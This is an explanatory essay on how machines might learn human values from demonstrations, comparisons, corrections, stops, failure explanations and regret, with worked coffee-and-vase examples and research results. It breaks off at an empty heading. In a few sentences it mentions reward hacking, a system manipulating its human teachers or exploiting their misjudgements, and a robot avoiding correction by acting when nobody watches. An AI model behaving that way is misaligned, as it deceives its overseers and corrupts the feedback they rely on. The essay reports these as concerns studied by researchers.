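# Learning Human Values from Mistakes, Corrections and Regret

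## The signals people give when something goes wrong

Value learning is the study of how a machine can find out what people want. Most work in the field represents what people want as a *reward function*, a rule that scores each outcome or course of behaviour by how much a person wants it. A program can then search for behaviour that scores well, but the rule itself is hard to obtain. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims and it is hard to write down exactly how much of one to trade for another. Gaps in a hand-written rule also matter, because a program that maximises a score tends to exploit them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases of this "reward hacking", including programs that quit a game early to avoid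 losing points.

Researchers therefore have the machine infer the reward function from *signals*. A signal is anything a person does or says that the machine treats as evidence of what the person wants. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) count pushing a robot's arm, switching the robot off, and even a row of shoes lined up at the entrance, since somebody made the effort to arrange them. The most familiar signals are examples of good behaviour and choices between options. But people also reveal a lot about what they want when they fail at a task, stop a machine or change its work, explain what went wrong, or later regret a choice. It is less clear whether a machine can learn from these signals what people *disvalue*, meaning what they object to for its own sake, and when the signals would mislead it.

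### Learning from examples and from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works from examples. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns by trial and error how to behave. Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starting with behaviour assumed to be optimal and finding the reward function that would make it so. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that act well in a particular domain. A program could copy the expert's moves instead, but a reward function is often a much shorter description of the same behaviour. One limit, which Ng and Russell recognised, is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the method needs somebody who can perform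 the task well, that the machine struggles to outdo its teacher, and that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, learns from people's choices. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calls it the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences. A developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. People then pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and each pick is called a *comparison*. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks. Finally, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method from a 2017 paper on learning rewards from preferences to the instruction-following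 language models of 2022. Developers have since added AI judges to the human ones, and some newer methods train directly on the choices without a separate reward model, as *CAMEL* (2026) describes. Comparisons are easy to give, but each one carries little information. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) consider them a very limited part of the feedback people can give a machine.

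### A cup of coffee and a vase

A robot arm might carry a full cup of coffee across a table that holds a glass vase and other fragile things. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar case, in which a robot brings a mug down from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby. The paper describes what the person wants as a set of weights on features of the task, such as keeping the mug upright or moving it close to the table. The person knows the weights and the robot has to guess them. In the coffee example, one of the weights would be on distance from the vase.

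A *demonstration* is the person's own performance of the task, offered or observed as an example of good behaviour. For example, she takes hold of the robot's arm and guides it round the vase. A demonstration covers the whole task and does not depend on anything the robot has done, but the person has to know how to do the task well.

A *correction* is a change a person makes to what the robot is doing or has produced. For example, she might push the moving arm lower or redraw its path afterwards. She only has to know a better path than the robot's, not the best one. A correction to text is called an *edit*. An *intervention* is stepping in to stop the robot or take over, and it includes her choice of when to do so. The simplest intervention is pressing the off switch, which ends the run without offering an alternative.

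Corrections and interventions often occur together, and researchers define the terms differently. Kaufmann and colleagues call a change made after the run a correction and one made during it an intervention. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, instead separate when a person steps in from how she then redirects the robot. In their data, 876 corrections from 120 people, the new paths were the better guide to where a person wanted the robot to go, while the robot's behaviour just before she stepped in was a good predictor of corrections. This is a reason to treat the timing and the redirection as separate signals, even when a single hand movement supplies both.

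A *failure explanation* is a statement in words of what went wrong and why it was bad, such as "You went too close to the vase, and I can't replace it." Pushing the arm away would not teach the robot that the vase was the concern, or why. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one person teaching the other by message. Teachers judged the learner's play in 63% of games and described features of the task in 34%, but told the learner outright what to do in only 6%. A failure explanation combines a judgement with a description, and people already give both when they teach.

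*Felt regret* is the emotion, or its expression, of wishing one had chosen otherwise. After the vase breaks, she wishes she had not told the robot to hurry, or had moved the vase first. She regrets her own choice, and her regret concerns the robot's behaviour only insofar as her choice affected it. *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) cites a widely accepted definition that ties regret to self-blame and to the thought that another decision would have left one better off. Disappointment involves a different comparison. According to *Once bitten, twice shy*, a disappointed person has in mind a better outcome that the *same* choice might have brought. She would feel disappointment, for example, if she had chosen sensibly but a motor failed.

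*Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets* points out that people can regret a choice without knowing how the alternative would have gone, since they can imagine it. Regret also does not always mean that things turned out badly. Matarazzo and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 336 participants, on stories about a woman facing a career decision. When circumstances forced her choice, participants attributed high regret to her even if the result was good. Such regret reveals an option she wanted and lost. Once voiced, regret is a form of *hindsight feedback*, the judgements people give after seeing the outcome of a choice.

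Metz, Lindner and colleagues rank demonstrations and descriptions among the kinds of feedback that take the most effort to give. They note that unprompted feedback also requires attention, because the person must spot the right moment herself. Losey and colleagues subtract the person's physical effort from the reward, so a robot that constantly needs pushing scores badly.

| Signal | Who acts | When | Cost to the person | What it could reveal |
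|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person | Before the robot's run | High: time and skill | A whole way of doing the task |
| Comparison | The robot; the person picks | After two runs | Low | Which run she likes more |
| Correction | The robot, then the person | During or after the run | Moderate: thought, sometimes force | What to change, and in which direction |
| Intervention | The robot, until the person steps in | During the run, ideally before any harm | Brief to perform, but she has to keep watching | When going on became worse than stopping |
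| Failure explanation | The person, in words | Usually after the outcome | Moderate: she must find the cause and say it | The reason, which may hold in other cases |
| Felt regret | The person, about her own choice | After the outcome | Little to voice, but any harm is already done | Which choice she would undo |

### Whose mistake?

Researchers use "mistake" to mean an error by the person, an error by the system, or an error in the signal itself. A learning system should respond differently to each.

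A person makes a mistake when she slips or misjudges while pursuing what she wants. For example, she might guide a robot's arm herself and clip a vase. If the robot treated her movement as an example of good behaviour, it would learn to clip vases, which she doesn't want. The robot needs a further assumption to tell which parts of her behaviour express her values, because it can't work this out from the behaviour alone.

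A system errs when it does something the person using it objects to. Losey and colleagues include both incompetence, such as tilting a cup so far that it will spill, and violations of personal preference, such as carrying the cup higher above the table than the person likes. The person's response is an imperfect record of either kind of error. Wang and Fitzgerald note that people's decisions to step in do not always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing. The number of interventions can therefore differ from the number of failures.

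A signal is in error when the robot takes from it something other than what the person meant. For example, a person may press the robot's arm down to lower a cup and tip the cup with the same push. Losey and colleagues found that people's pushes on a jointed arm were noisy in this way, and that a robot learning from every aspect of a push learned things nobody intended. Their remedy was to let each push change the robot's estimate only for the feature the person was most likely trying to correct. People also make mistakes when they compare options. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers in a 2017 experiment, which much of RLHF builds on, simulated human judges and assumed they would pick the wrong option 10% of the time.

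A clumsy movement can be both the person's own error and an error in the signal. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of learning from human takeovers, scored the actions people took when they stepped in and found them further from the best available action than the actions in their demonstrations. Over roughly 40,000 recorded steps of human control, the robot's final policy chose actions at least as good as the person's in the same situations. A poor takeover becomes an error in the signal when the robot learns to copy it, although the person only meant that the robot should stop what it was doing.

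### Two senses of regret

In machine learning, *technical regret* is the amount by which a choice falls short of the best available choice, even if nobody feels regret. Suppose the person loses 2 points to delay if the robot takes the long way round the vase. The short way causes no delay but has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase, which would lose her 50 points, so the average loss is 5 points. Sending the robot the short way has a technical regret of 3, whether or not the vase survives. If it does survive, she will probably feel no regret. If she picks the long way and a freak jolt breaks the vase anyway, her choice has a technical regret of zero, but she may still feel terrible.

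Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used the technical sense of regret to explain how people compare stretches of behaviour. Most earlier work had assumed that people prefer whichever stretch contains more reward. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward because it has lost nothing yet. The second does better on technical regret because its driver made the best choice available, and they suspect that most readers would also prefer it. In their data, technical regret predicted people's real choices better than total reward did. They add that people can probably judge either the decision or the outcome, so they might favour a winning lottery ticket for its outcome but not as a decision.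 Which one they judge would depend on their training and on how the question appears in the interface.

### Worse than the alternative, or bad in itself

In Jeon and colleagues' formal account, a person who switches a robot off is choosing between stopping it now and letting it carry on. The choice implies only that stopping was at least as good. The person would switch the robot off if carrying on were worth 8 and stopping 9, and also if carrying on were worth −100 and stopping 0. A bigger gap makes the choice more likely, but adding the same number to both options does not change its probability, so the robot cannot tell from the choice whether either reward is above or below zero. The account therefore supports less than their claim that a robot switched off in a panic should infer that what it was about to do has "a tragically low reward".

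The same holds for most of the signals in the table. A comparison ranks two runs. According to Wang and Fitzgerald, a correction shows a more acceptable alternative, though not necessarily the person's ideal, and it does not show that the original path was terrible. A ranking is enough to choose between two routes past the vase, but not to decide whether the robot should carry the cup at all, because nobody compared either route with leaving the coffee on the counter.

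A person can instead give an absolute verdict, such as a thumbs-down or a mark out of ten, but such verdicts are hard to keep consistent. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a judgement of a single case has no built-in reference point, so the person must keep her own standard steady, and in practice people tend to judge against the behaviour they have come to expect. Explaining the failure in words may work better, because the person can name the reference point: "I'd rather have no coffee than risk that vase." This is still a comparison, but the alternative is doing nothing, so it comes much closer to showing what she disvalues.

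### What a good signal needs

Metz, Lindner and colleagues drew seven qualities of good feedback, including ease, precision, lack of bias and informativeness, from a survey of 141 papers. A signal that arises when something goes wrong mainly needs to be informative, truthful, easy to collect, and hard for the system to influence.

More informative feedback tends to take more effort to give. A demonstration covers a whole task but requires skill and time, whereas a comparison takes moments but conveys little. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Descriptions of features, which are closer to explanations than to demonstrations, generally gave the best results. But software generated all the feedback from a known reward function, so the result is evidence about how much information a description can carry and hardly any evidence about how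 well people would describe features.

The truthfulness of feedback depends on systematic bias as much as on random error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and inconsistent between judges. More data can average out the noise but not a bias that judges share, such as the preference for longer or more expert-seeming answers that Metz, Lindner and colleagues mention.

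Influence is the hardest of the four to test for, because a system that shapes the signal also shapes the evidence that it is doing well. Kaufmann and colleagues report a concern that a system may have an incentive to manipulate the people who teach it, or may learn to exploit their errors of judgement. The robot could influence the signal without intending to. If it learns to avoid being pushed, it might carry the cup more carefully, or it might carry it when nobody is at the table. A system can also influence regret, because regret depends on what the person knows or imagines about the choice she did not make, and the system may be her only source of information about it.

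## How much each signal can reveal in theory

To compare a push on a robot's arm with a press of its off switch, researchers need a single account of how signals depend on what people want. Several studies build on an account that Jeon and colleagues call *reward-rational choice* and apply to the off switch. It treats every signal as a choice between options, even when the person did not think of herself as choosing.

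The account has three parts. The *choice set* contains the options the person had when she gave the signal. A mapping links each option to a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through. The mapping is necessary because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or the press of a button. Finally, a formula gives the probability that she picks a particular option c:

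P(c) ∝ exp(β × r(c))

Here r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that c stands for, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. The robot starts with many possible reward functions and, after seeing her choice, gives more weight to those that would have made it likely.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option. If we know only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best, the formula describes those choices while assuming as little else about the person as possible.

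### Three paths for a cup of coffee

Suppose a robot can carry the coffee along three paths. Each fragile object it passes over makes the outcome worse for the person by a, and each metre of travel makes it worse by b. The robot doesn't know a or b. Their true values are 1 and 0.5, so path A is the best.

| Path | Fragile objects | Length | Cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 m | 3b | 1.5 |
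| B | 1 | 2 m | a + 2b | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 m | 3a + b | 3.5 |

When β is 1, a person who could demonstrate any of these paths would choose A 57% of the time, B 35% and C 8%. When β is 5, she would choose A 92% of the time. If she never errs, inequalities replace the probabilities, because the option she chooses must be at least as good by her values as any other in her choice set.

A demonstration is a choice from all the paths she could have shown. If she demonstrates A, then A costs no more than B, so 3b ≤ a + 2b, which means b ≤ a. She would therefore go at least a metre out of her way to avoid one object. A must also cost no more than C, which gives b ≤ 1.5a, but this already follows from b ≤ a.

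A comparison involves only two paths, and how much it reveals depends heavily on which pair the robot shows her. If she prefers B to C, then a + 2b ≤ 3a + b, or b ≤ 2a. If the robot had asked about A and B instead, her answer would have given b ≤ a, the same constraint the demonstration gave.

A correction starts from a path the robot has already chosen. If the robot sets out along C and she redirects it to B, the robot can infer that B is at least as good for her as C, so again b ≤ 2a. This is weaker than what it would learn from a demonstration of A, since it still allows an object to matter less to her than a metre.

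An emergency stop compares the rest of the robot's path with standing still. Standing still carries no penalty here, so the stop reveals something only if the delivered coffee has a value, v. If she stops the robot as it sets off along C, then v ≤ 3a + b, meaning the coffee is not worth the trip. The robot cannot tell whether she objected to the objects or the distance. Unlike the other three signals, though, the stop compares path C with no delivery at all, so it is better evidence of disvalue if standing still is neutral for her.

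Jeon and colleagues apply the same method to language. They map an instruction such as "Do not go into the water" to all the trajectories that fit it. Staying still also fits the instruction, but a person who wanted that would probably have told the robot to stay put. Considering what else the person could have said helps the robot interpret the instruction. A robot could interpret a failure explanation in the same way.

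Jeon and colleagues do not discuss felt regret, but their recipe extends to it. If a person regrets sending the robot along B and has A in mind as the alternative, her regret implies b ≤ a. But the robot would have to know which alternative she was thinking of, and people often leave that out. They also point out that people choose which kind of signal to give. A person who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, so her decision suggests that stopping was the more suitable response.

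### When the person could not have done better

Now suppose the person lacks the skill to guide the robot along A, so she demonstrates B. If the robot assumes she could have shown any of the three paths, it infers that B costs her no more than A, which gives b ≥ a, and no more than C, which gives b ≤ 2a. The first inference is false, because an object costs her twice as much as a metre, and the robot made it by treating her lack of skill as a preference.

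The false conclusion also makes the robot more certain. Only the ratio of a to b affects which path is best, so each ratio corresponds to a direction in a quarter circle. The *feasible region* is the set of reward functions still consistent with the signals. If the robot knew that she could show only B or C, the feasible region would cover about 70% of the quarter circle and include the true reward function. Because the robot believes that she could also have shown A, its feasible region covers only about 20% and excludes the true reward function.

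Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, prove that this happens more generally. They assume that a person always picks the best option available to her. A robot that overestimates her abilities is then at least as confident as one that uses her real choice set, and in the worst case it becomes fully confident of the wrong reward function. A robot that underestimates her abilities learns nothing in the worst case. Their example also involves a cup of coffee, this time held by a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The best she can do is spill three-quarters of the cup, so a robot that assumes she could have kept it upright infers that she wants to spill it.

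A correction can avoid this error. If she redirects the robot from C to B, then b ≤ 2a holds whether or not she could have managed A, because the robot compares B only with C, its original path. But this depends on how the robot interprets the correction. For a physical push, Jeon and colleagues define the choice set as every push the person could have made. If one of those pushes would have led to A, the robot concludes that she rejected A and makes the same mistake as before. It is safer for the robot to compare only the old path with the new one, but it learns less that way.

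Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that watching a person is a slow way to discover her choice set, because people try to show good behaviour and seldom show the worst they could do. With two possible demonstrations, one good and one bad, and β at 5, there is at most a 29% chance that the bad one appears in 50 attempts. They instead have the robot generate alternatives that the person could probably have produced. It adds small slips to her demonstration, removes some of her commands, or holds her commands steadier. It then looks for values that would make her actual demonstration better than these alternatives.

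The researchers tested the method with ten students, who used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate well. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The method estimated the intended reward function more accurately than a standard method that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred its results. The study is small, but it is one of the few tests of these ideas with human teachers.

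Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) appear to give the opposite advice in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. They simulated people and robots in four small grid worlds with patches of lava to find out which errors of this kind do the most harm. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real choice set.

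The typical loss was zero, since a mistaken belief often left the robot's best route unchanged. One kind of error was far worse, with an average loss of 2.06 and a worst-case loss of 24.7. The other kinds averaged between −0.04 (a slight gain) and 0.23. The harmful error occurred when the person lacked the best option and had options that the robot did not know about. Her choice could then be the worst one in the robot's assumed set, and the robot would conclude that she wanted long routes through lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one.

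The coffee example shows how both can be right. The person demonstrates B, and her real options are B and C.

| Options the robot assumes | What it concludes | Path it might then take |
|---|---|---|
| B and C (correct) | b ≤ 2a | A or B |
| A, B and C | a ≤ b ≤ 2a | B |
| A and B | b ≥ a | B or C |
| B only | Nothing | Any |

A robot that assumes only A and B might send the coffee over all three fragile objects. Adding C to its assumed set prevents this, as Freedman and colleagues would predict, because the set then includes a worse option that she turned down. But removing A is better still, because A causes the false conclusion. A small set is safe only if the person could do everything in it, which Jonnavittula and Losey's proof assumes.

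### What people never do

A robot can also learn from what people don't do. If people in a hurry always walk round the same patch of floor, something there may be off limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this idea into a method. The robot starts with a simple reward function, such as a preference for short routes, and predicts which routes people will take. It then adds the prohibition that rules out as many of the predicted routes as possible without ruling out any that somebody took. It repeats this step until another prohibition would barely improve the fit.

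In the coffee example, a robot that knew only that longer paths are worse would expect people to choose C. If they always chose A, it could infer that passing over fragile objects was forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry tried the method on a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations. The prohibitions it found were real, but it missed a ban on one diagonal move, which hardly anyone heading for the goal would have made anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold for adding prohibitions, many of the ones it added were false. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method, which had already learned from walks across the empty space, correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also marked three clear squares as blocked.

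People may leave out a behaviour because they object to it or because they are unable to do it, so its absence is ambiguous evidence of their values. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and accelerates gently because of a weak engine. Their method treats both as constraints, which is enough to predict how the car will move, but only the speed limit reflects what anybody wants. The method also requires every demonstration to respect the prohibition. If one person touches a vase by accident, the robot can no longer infer that touching vases is forbidden, unless somebody removes that demonstration from the data.

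### How fast each signal narrows the possibilities

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares four signals by the size of the feasible region each one leaves. Each inequality rules out some possible weights, so a smaller region means less doubt about the reward function. The comparison assumes an ideal teacher who knows the true reward function and never makes an error.

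Larian and colleagues first gave the robot five signals of one kind in a small grid world with two features. Demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They then varied the number of signals from one to 20, with 100 random samples for each number, and the order stayed the same. A single demonstration left only a narrow region, because it compares the teacher's action at every step with the actions she did not take. Comparisons came close to demonstrations after about 15 signals. Additional corrections and stops soon did little to narrow the region further, because they mostly repeated what earlier ones had revealed.

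The count treats one demonstration as equal to one press of a button, which makes demonstrations look better than they should. Ranking the signals by how much they reveal per minute of a person's time might give quite a different order. Other researchers use demonstrations much more sparingly. *MAVRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several kinds of feedback together, gave the robot in its grid worlds one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops.

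With unlimited signals, the order in Larian and colleagues' grid world changed. Comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations show only that the best path beats the others, however many the teacher gives. Comparisons can also rank two poor paths, even if they start from different places. Corrections can do this too, but only if the paths start from the same place. A stop compares a path with a shortened version of itself, so it reveals nothing about features absent from that path.

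The paper proves that comparisons leave a smaller region than each of the other three signals. The order among those three comes from calculations for one grid world. The proof excludes cases in which the other signals already determine every comparison, such as the coffee example. There, once a demonstration of A shows that b ≤ a, the robot can infer that the person prefers B to C.

An earlier experiment by Jeon and colleagues fits this pattern. A robot in simulated grid worlds could ask for demonstrations, comparisons or both, and it chose the question that would narrow the possibilities most. Demonstrations helped most at the start but added little later, while comparisons were slower but ended up more precise. It was most efficient to begin with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons.

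However, the size of the feasible region can be misleading, because some doubts matter more than others. Larian and colleagues also used grid worlds with lava, where the robot lost 8 points for stepping on lava and only 0.05 for an ordinary step. When the robot received signals at random, stops led to better behaviour in new layouts than comparisons did. The teacher's stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, whereas the two random paths in a comparison seldom differed in whether they touched it. Stops narrowed the feasible region least, but they happened to concern what the teacher most wanted to avoid. This result depends on the teacher stopping the robot at the right moments, which real people may not do.

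Stops did worse when software picked the most informative layouts and signals. The software needed an average of 12 lava layouts to teach with stops, compared with 5.5 with demonstrations. Across a set of 50 such layouts, stops left an average technical regret of 0.188, while the other three signals left none.

### What more data cannot settle

Some uncertainty remains no matter how much feedback the robot receives. If every path through a kitchen had the same length, no feedback there could reveal how much the person minds distance. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a second environment offers contrasts that the first cannot produce, some wrong reward function fits all possible feedback from the first and fails in the second. They also drew feasible regions for 200 small layouts, assuming every optimal demonstration was available. Some layouts almost determined the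 reward function, while others left a wide range of possibilities.

To address this, they propose teaching in several environments, chosen so that each adds contrasts missing from the others. In ordinary grid worlds, rewards learned this way led to perfect behaviour in layouts the robot had never seen, while rewards learned from the same number of signals spread at random did not. The teacher again knew the true reward function and made no errors, and the authors leave noisy human feedback to future work.

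In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what each source of data cannot reveal about a reward function, even when the data are infinite. Demonstrations by a perfect expert cannot rule out any reward function under which the same actions are best. They might show that a person will walk an extra metre to avoid a vase, but not whether she would walk a kilometre, so a robot could not learn from them how bad a broken vase would be.

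Demonstrations also can't distinguish a small chance of a large loss from a guaranteed smaller one. In the earlier vase example, the person lost 5 points on average when the robot went the short way, because there was a small chance of a 50-point loss. Her demonstrations would look the same if she lost 5 points every time the robot went that way, whether or not anything broke. In a narrower kitchen where the vase breaks half the time, she would lose 25 points on average if the loss comes from the vase breaking, but still 5 if it comes from the route itself. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from such data can be almost arbitrarily wrong wherever the effects of actions have changed.

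Signals that people give after seeing an outcome can avoid this problem. If a person compared a run that broke the vase with an otherwise identical run that did not, her preference would show that the breakage matters. A complaint or an expression of regret after the breakage might show the same, if she made clear what she was reacting to.

Comparisons of whole runs from the same starting point rank the runs but, like the off switch, don't show whether any of them was bad in itself. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons can reveal this if people can also compare a single step with an empty stretch in which nothing happens. Choosing nothing over the step shows that the step has negative value.

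Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the environment where it learned. It needs only a reward function that recommends the right actions there, and most of the sources that Skalse and colleagues examine are good enough for that. The exception is when actions have uncertain results and the robot learns from comparisons by a person who never errs. These comparisons show which outcomes she prefers but not by how much, which the robot needs to know to weigh a small chance of a bad outcome. Combining sources helps when each resolves ambiguity that the other doesn't, but most sources leave similar ambiguities in a single environment. Skalse and colleagues, like Larian and colleagues, conclude that data from several environments would help more.

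### When the teacher makes errors

Errors can make comparisons more informative. In the coffee example, a person who never errs always prefers A to B and B to C, so the robot learns only that b ≤ a. Suppose instead that she errs exactly as the formula predicts, with β at 1. She then prefers B to C 82% of the time and A to B 62% of the time. From these rates the robot can calculate that B is 1.5 points better than C and A is 0.5 points better than B. Solving 2a − b = 1.5 and a − b = 0.5 gives the true values, a = 1 and b = 0.5.

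The close calls where she wavers reveal how strongly she feels. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the errors and on seeing each pair many times. Most other patterns of error would not reveal the strength of a preference. They also assume that the robot has the right model of how people err, an assumption they think is unlikely to hold exactly in practice.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in simulated feedback. They used six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features, and comparisons between descriptions. Of the ten environments, six involved a simulated body learning to move, one used a robot arm, and three were driving tasks. The robot trained on 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback, to which the researchers added random noise.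 The noise mainly affected close calls, much as β would predict.

Increasing the noise affected descriptions least. The reward functions learned from them stayed close to the true one, while those learned from ratings and comparisons drifted further away. This may be partly because the software produced the descriptions by grouping similar moments and giving each group its average true reward, which is more information than most people could supply.

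Corrections gave less consistent results. A moderate amount of noise sometimes improved the robot's final behaviour, especially when it learned from corrections. The researchers suggest that noise kept the robot from giving too much weight to tiny differences between the original and corrected behaviour. The corrections were also unusually good, because an expert program supplied them and the researchers discarded any that failed to improve on the original. The simulation therefore does not cover people who can improve on the robot's behaviour but cannot perform the task well themselves, even though corrections should have the greatest advantage over demonstrations for these people.

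Reward functions learned from corrections and demonstrations resembled the true one least, even without noise, but some of them still trained robots well. In one environment, where a simulated human body learns to walk, robots trained with a learned reward function that matched the true one poorly performed nearly as well as the expert. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned what people want, and a poor match might become apparent only when the robot's surroundings change.

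Metz and colleagues also combined all six kinds of feedback by averaging the reward functions learned from each. The combination matched the best single kind in one running task, but in a walking task it did no better than the six kinds did on average.

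## Why separating values from mistakes needs an extra assumption

All the methods described so far assume some link between what a person wants and what she does, usually the formula in which she is more likely to choose better options. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot can't also learn this link from behaviour, however much it observes.

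They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner includes her good sense as well as her biases and slips. Her behaviour is p(R), the planner applied to the reward function. The robot observes only this behaviour and has to work out both p and R from it.

Suppose she always steers the coffee round the vase. The obvious explanation is that she wants the vase intact and plans well, but she might instead want to smash it and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would serve her. This second explanation replaces the reward function R with its reverse, −R, and the planner p with an anti-rational planner, −p, which does for any reward function what p would do for its reverse. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. She might also want nothing and move her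 arm that way out of habit.

Any reward function fits, because some possible planner ignores the reward function and produces exactly the behaviour observed. Feedback from more environments helped with the ambiguities in the previous section, but it may not help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the robot knows what she would do in every situation it might see her in.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. A robot that only had to predict the person could likewise use any of these explanations. But if the robot acts for her, whether it should protect the vase or smash it depends on which explanation is true. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would give it at least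 half of the worst possible technical regret.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The strange explanations seem needlessly complicated, which would be a reason to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than that behaviour.

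The strange explanations are almost that simple. One consists of the behaviour, a rule that the person does it whatever she wants, and a reward of zero. In another, she gets a point for whatever she actually does, and at each step she chooses the action that gives the most points. Under this second explanation she never makes a mistake, so clipping the vase counts as something she wanted to do.

A sensible explanation has to contain more detail. For example, people will pay more or less for something after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full account of a person's values would have to include how strongly this affects them and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need a judgment about what is rational where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot looking for the simplest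 explanation would probably choose a strange one.

That conclusion is partly a conjecture, because nobody has written down the sensible explanation and measured its complexity. The result also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make any explanation short. But the case of the person who wants the opposite doesn't depend on the conjecture, because reversing both parts of the sensible explanation adds very little complexity, however complex that explanation is. So the robot can't use simplicity to determine which outcomes she values and which she disvalues.

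People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which behaviour reflects values and which reflects error.

Even an observer who could see inside a person's head would need such assumptions. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The observer could use her reasoning to decide between these explanations, but only if they could tell which parts of it were about the cards and which were about Bob.

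### Regret as a normative assumption

Armstrong proposed that the robot could assume people reveal something true about what they want when they feel or express regret. No observation could prove this assumption, because it is part of how the robot defines a person's values, so it has to be judged by whether people would accept that definition.

In his example, a person has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says whether she is happy or unhappy with the gift. Strictly speaking, a complaint would express disappointment, because she did not choose the gift, but the reasoning also applies to regret.

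Her reward function has four weights:

- α is how much more she wants the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much she likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is how much more she likes saying it if she got the sword.
- δ is how much more she likes saying it if she got the iPhone.

At this stage the robot treats her words as mere actions, with no meaning.

She says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. If she is rational, saying "happy" must have non-negative value for her after the sword, so β + γ ≥ 0, and non-positive value after the iPhone, so β + δ ≤ 0. If she is anti-rational, both inequalities are reversed. Her answers give no information about α in either case, because she had no influence over the gift. The regret assumption adds that what she says reflects what she wants, so α is positive, meaning she wants the sword.

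But the assumption doesn't show that she is rational. She may want the sword and want to lie about it, but be so bad at lying that she tells the truth every time.

Armstrong's remedy is to let her act as well as speak. Suppose she can do something to improve her chances of getting the sword, and she does it. Four explanations fit both her words and her actions:

| What she wants | What she wants to say | Planner this requires | Fits the regret assumption? |
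|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | The truth | Rational throughout | Yes |
| Sword | A lie | Rational when acting, anti-rational when speaking | Yes |
| iPhone | The truth | Anti-rational throughout | No |
| iPhone | A lie | Anti-rational when acting, rational when speaking | No |

The regret assumption rules out the last two rows. Simplicity then favours the first row over the second, because a planner that works the same way throughout is simpler than one that switches. Repeating the experiment in different forms strengthens the case if her actions keep matching her words. The robot needs the regret assumption as well as simplicity, because the third row is as simple as the first.

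### Armstrong's doubts

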